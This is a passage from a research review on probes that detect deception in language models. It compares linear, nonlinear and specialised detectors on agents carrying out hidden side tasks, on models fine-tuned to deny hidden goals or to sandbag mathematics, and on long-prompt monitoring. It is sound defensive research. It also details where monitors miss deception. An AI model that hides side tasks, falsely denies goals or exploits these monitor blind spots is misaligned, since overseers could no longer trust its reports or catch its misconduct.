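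Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts for only 2.5%. They infer that the probes detect intent rather than the content of a statement. This is plausible, but the share that a factor explains depends on how much the researchers vary it, and all the training sets consisted of short factual statements. Content might have explained more of the variation if some sets had contained excuses or sales talk. The result held on the large Llama model, where the instructions accounted for 71.0%, but the researchers compared specialized probes only on Gemma.

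### One detector for 28 families of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on as many kinds of falsehood as they could collect. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic, format or how the falsehood arose.

The detector targets only statements that the model believes to be false, not misleading truths like Bronston's. The labels do not depend on the model's intentions. Each falsehood in the training data contradicts either something already established in the transcript, such as a search result, or a fact that any competent model should know. The researchers could therefore use the same labels for every model, and they estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

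About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. A detector can't succeed by treating every "no" as a lie, or by checking only whether the first answer was false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four detectors, all of which read six layers. These are their sizes for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model they tested:

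| Detector | What it reads | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one direction per layer at one token, with the six results averaged | 24,582 |
| Small neural network | the same activations, combined nonlinearly | 6.3 million |
| Covariance | averages over many tokens, and how the activations vary together | 3.2 million |
| Axial | many tokens and all six layers, through a small transformer | 7.3 million |

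The axial detector is a single detector, but it reads more than one direction. It can combine signals from different layers or tokens and apply different rules in different contexts. Even so, it is tiny compared with the 17 billion parameters that this Qwen model uses for each token.

### Catching an agent's hidden task

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent does an ordinary job with software tools. In some runs, the agent also has instructions to complete a second task the user did not request. After each tool use, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote in the answer "No", then "Yes", and subtracted the detector's score for "Yes" from its score for "No".

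Subtracting the score for "Yes" from the score for "No" removes whatever raises both. For example, an honest conversation about burglary might score 5 with the answer "No" and 7 with "Yes", which would be a false confession. A deceptive conversation might score 5 with "No" and 3 with "Yes". The scores for "No" are the same, but the difference is −2 for the honest conversation and 2 for the deceptive one.

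The follow-up question also changes what the detector has to recognize. An agent can carry out a hidden task without saying anything false, but if it then answers "No", it falsely denies having done so. The detector now has to recognize a false denial in a standard form, whatever the hidden task was. Different kinds of misconduct may look more alike at that point than they did earlier, which would reduce the need for a separate detector for each.

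The strongest detector had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions. On BashArena, a second benchmark for agents, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap can be much wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance detector caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's suspicious steps than the large language model Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

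Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers reached the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. They drew equally from all 28 families at every training-set size, so the improvement came from more examples of the same families and does not show how much adding another family would help.

The simplest detector, the linear one, did surprisingly well. On new examples from the training families, linear probes at single layers averaged an AUROC of 0.925 for Qwen3.5-397B, while the axial detector scored 0.998. On SHADE-Arena, all four detectors scored within 0.05 of one another for most of the larger models. The exception was with Kimi K3 as the agent, where the linear detector scored 0.89 and the axial and covariance detectors scored 0.98. Those two also used more tokens than the linear one, so their advantage doesn't show that detecting deception requires a nonlinear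 rule.

Several details of the test favored the probes. The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt, while the probes used the agent's activations, which depend on everything it has read. If the prompt contained the order to carry out the hidden task, a probe might partly detect that order. This can't fully explain the results, because the innocent examples included steps the same agents took before starting the hidden task. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data, so the false-positive rate could be higher in use.

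On BashArena, the general question caused too many false alarms in long runs, so the researchers used the broad detector with a narrower question that matched the threat: "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?"

### Denials of a hidden goal

Lies are harder to detect when nothing in the transcript contradicts them. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, created such cases at the UK AI Security Institute by fine-tuning two Qwen models to behave in a particular way and deny it. One version assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the denial was false.

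Researchers tested Apollo's probe and one of their own, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" On lies the models told because of a prompt, Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the other probe 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. On denials the models had been trained to give, it fell to 0.52 for Apollo's probe and 0.65 for the other.

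The thresholds were part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues had set them on ordinary instructions and replies, and they no longer suited the scores on the denials, where both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their detectors on seven of the same fine-tuned models and one of their own. The axial detector's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics.

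This is a clear improvement on a median of 0.75, but the comparison isn't exact, because the two teams asked different questions and selected the answers differently. The new training data may also not explain all of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a baseline with no detector, which only compares how likely the model is to admit or deny the lie when asked. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial detector.

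The model they trained themselves shows a limit of any such detector. This model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. For business customers, the detector separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When a free-tier user asked about the same goal, the detector caught only 2% of the denials.

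Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not believe it has the goal. If so, the denial is not a lie, and using a better direction or a larger family would not change that. The mathematics model may be similar, since its denials became much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.93, once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior.

The broad detector also worked on falsehoods that the researchers had not fine-tuned any model to tell. Chinese models often repeat their government's position on sensitive political questions, and the researchers used another company's model to label the Chinese models' answers. All four detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

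### Do nonlinear probes solve the problem?

If a model realizes deception differently in different contexts, a nonlinear probe should in principle be able to follow it. Lewis's calculators show how. With a switch s and registers A and B, the carried digit is

A − sA + sB

No single direction can track this digit, but a quadratic probe can, because it uses products of pairs of numbers as well as the numbers themselves.

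Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried a quadratic probe and several others on real models. They trained on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration from a dataset called DolusChat, then tested on four settings from Liars' Bench. These are the average AUROCs for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, over all four settings and two layers:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
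|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one direction | 0.47 |
| Two-dimensional subspace for truth and negation | 0.48 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 |
| Trained on half of the test setting itself | 0.93 |

The first three did no better than guessing on average, although the last row shows that the activations contained a usable signal. On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the quadratic probe scored slightly higher than logistic regression, about 0.56 versus 0.50. Using sparse autoencoder features instead of the raw activations made little difference.

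The extra flexibility did not help because the training examples did not show which rule to learn. In one setting, where the model denied knowing something dangerous, logistic regression scored 0.13 to 0.14 on the Mistral model, so it ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. A quadratic probe can learn that a sign reverses in some context only if it has examples from that context.

More variety did not help in this study either, since training on all three types of lie together was not the best option in any test setting. The 1,000 training examples may have included too few of each type for the detector to learn what the types had in common. FIBS has about 150 times as many examples.

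But a large training set is not enough on its own. One of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested was also trained on DolusChat, using all 129,776 responses. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on the flat-earther and similar characters, but 0.03 on the test that separates honesty from following instructions. The researchers' own single-direction probe was trained only on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, yet it had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the characters in all three models they tested.

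Restricting a linear probe to a subspace can help too, but finding the right subspace is difficult. Yoo and Skapars first kept only the components that the role-play probe relied on most, but this transferred no better than using the full activations. They then kept the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the new setting, while still learning the weights from role-play. This probe did worse than guessing on sandbagging, perhaps because some of these components rise with deception in one setting and fall in the other.

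### Long prompts in production

Google's probes for Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so their results are evidence about running a monitor at scale, not about deception. The results also show that a monitor can miss cases for reasons unrelated to how the model realizes a concept.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of them harmless computer code. A probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. For example, suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5, every other token scores 0 and the threshold is 2. The probe would flag a 200-token prompt, where the average is 2.5, but miss a 900,000-token prompt, where the average is about 0.0006.

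Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts, which have many more places where harmless text might score high by chance.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
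| Highest single scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The second and third rows use probes that were trained the same way but combined differently at the end. The last row is the probe the researchers selected for further tests. Its short averages also use learned weights. Training on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

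No method was best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and it flagged about 7% of legitimate questions about computer security. Its overall error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The two-threshold system, which sends only uncertain cases to a language model, cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain, because the margins of error were wide. This system differs from a family of detectors matched to threats, because its second detector covers the same kinds of cases as the first but is more accurate and more expensive.

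### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have directly compared a set of specialized probes, with their alarms combined, to one broad probe using the same training examples and total false-positive rate. Natarajan and colleagues recommend combining specialized probes but tested them one at a time and reported only AUROC. Moustafa and colleagues propose a system that sends each conversation to the right specialized detector, but they leave both the system and testing at fixed false-positive rates to future work.

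The closest comparison is an experiment by Cooney and colleagues, who tested Apollo's probe against a version trained on the more varied data from Natarajan's study. They set both thresholds so that 1% of ordinary replies would raise an alarm, and tested the probes on about 30 models. The varied version had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original, and did worse on 19 models and better on 10. The more varied data therefore did not reliably improve a single-direction probe trained on all of it together. The experiment did not test how 16 separate probes would have done.

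Comparing detectors at equal false-positive rates matters because small changes to a threshold can have large effects. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce Apollo's results, they found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive role-play answers that the probe caught from 96% to 73%.

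A fair test would give both systems the same labeled examples from, say, ten kinds of deception. The researchers would set the thresholds so that each system as a whole flagged 1% of honest answers, including honest answers from models with a motive to lie. They would then test both systems on those ten kinds and on others left out of training. Ideally, they would also include a flexible detector like the axial one, and a version of the family that first identifies the kind of conversation.

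### Comparing the three options

| | One direction | One flexible detector | Family matched to threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable result | AUROC of 0.98 on characters who deny facts (von Klinski and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.987 on agents with hidden tasks (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | mean AUROC of 0.797 on ten datasets, choosing each probe afterwards (Natarajan and colleagues) |
| What it needs | examples that separate lying from whatever usually goes with it | a large and varied training set | a list of threats, with instructions or examples for each |
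| Main weakness | misses kinds of deception with little component along the direction | may learn separate rules that don't cover a new kind | covers only the listed threats, and every detector adds false alarms |

These scores can't be used to rank the options, because they come from different tests and models. Model size alone makes a large difference. In Cooney's experiment, Apollo's method had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on Gemma 2 9B, the model that Natarajan and colleagues used, and 0.95 on the model where it scored highest. Some of the variety that Natarajan and colleagues found may therefore be typical of small models.

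The flexible detector has the strongest results on realistic tasks, but it also had the most training data and was helped by a follow-up question. The linear detector in the same study had both advantages and performed nearly as well on most of the larger models. Engineers could therefore try better data and a follow-up question before replacing a linear probe with a more complicated detector.

The case for a family of specialised probes is strongest when a company knows which threat it faces but has few examples of it. Writing a new pair of instructions takes minutes, whereas FIBS required 28 data sources. An alarm from a specialised probe is also easier to interpret, because the probe's name suggests what to look for. However, correlations within Natarajan's groups are high, so an alarm from the "forgery" probe might just as well indicate an evasion.
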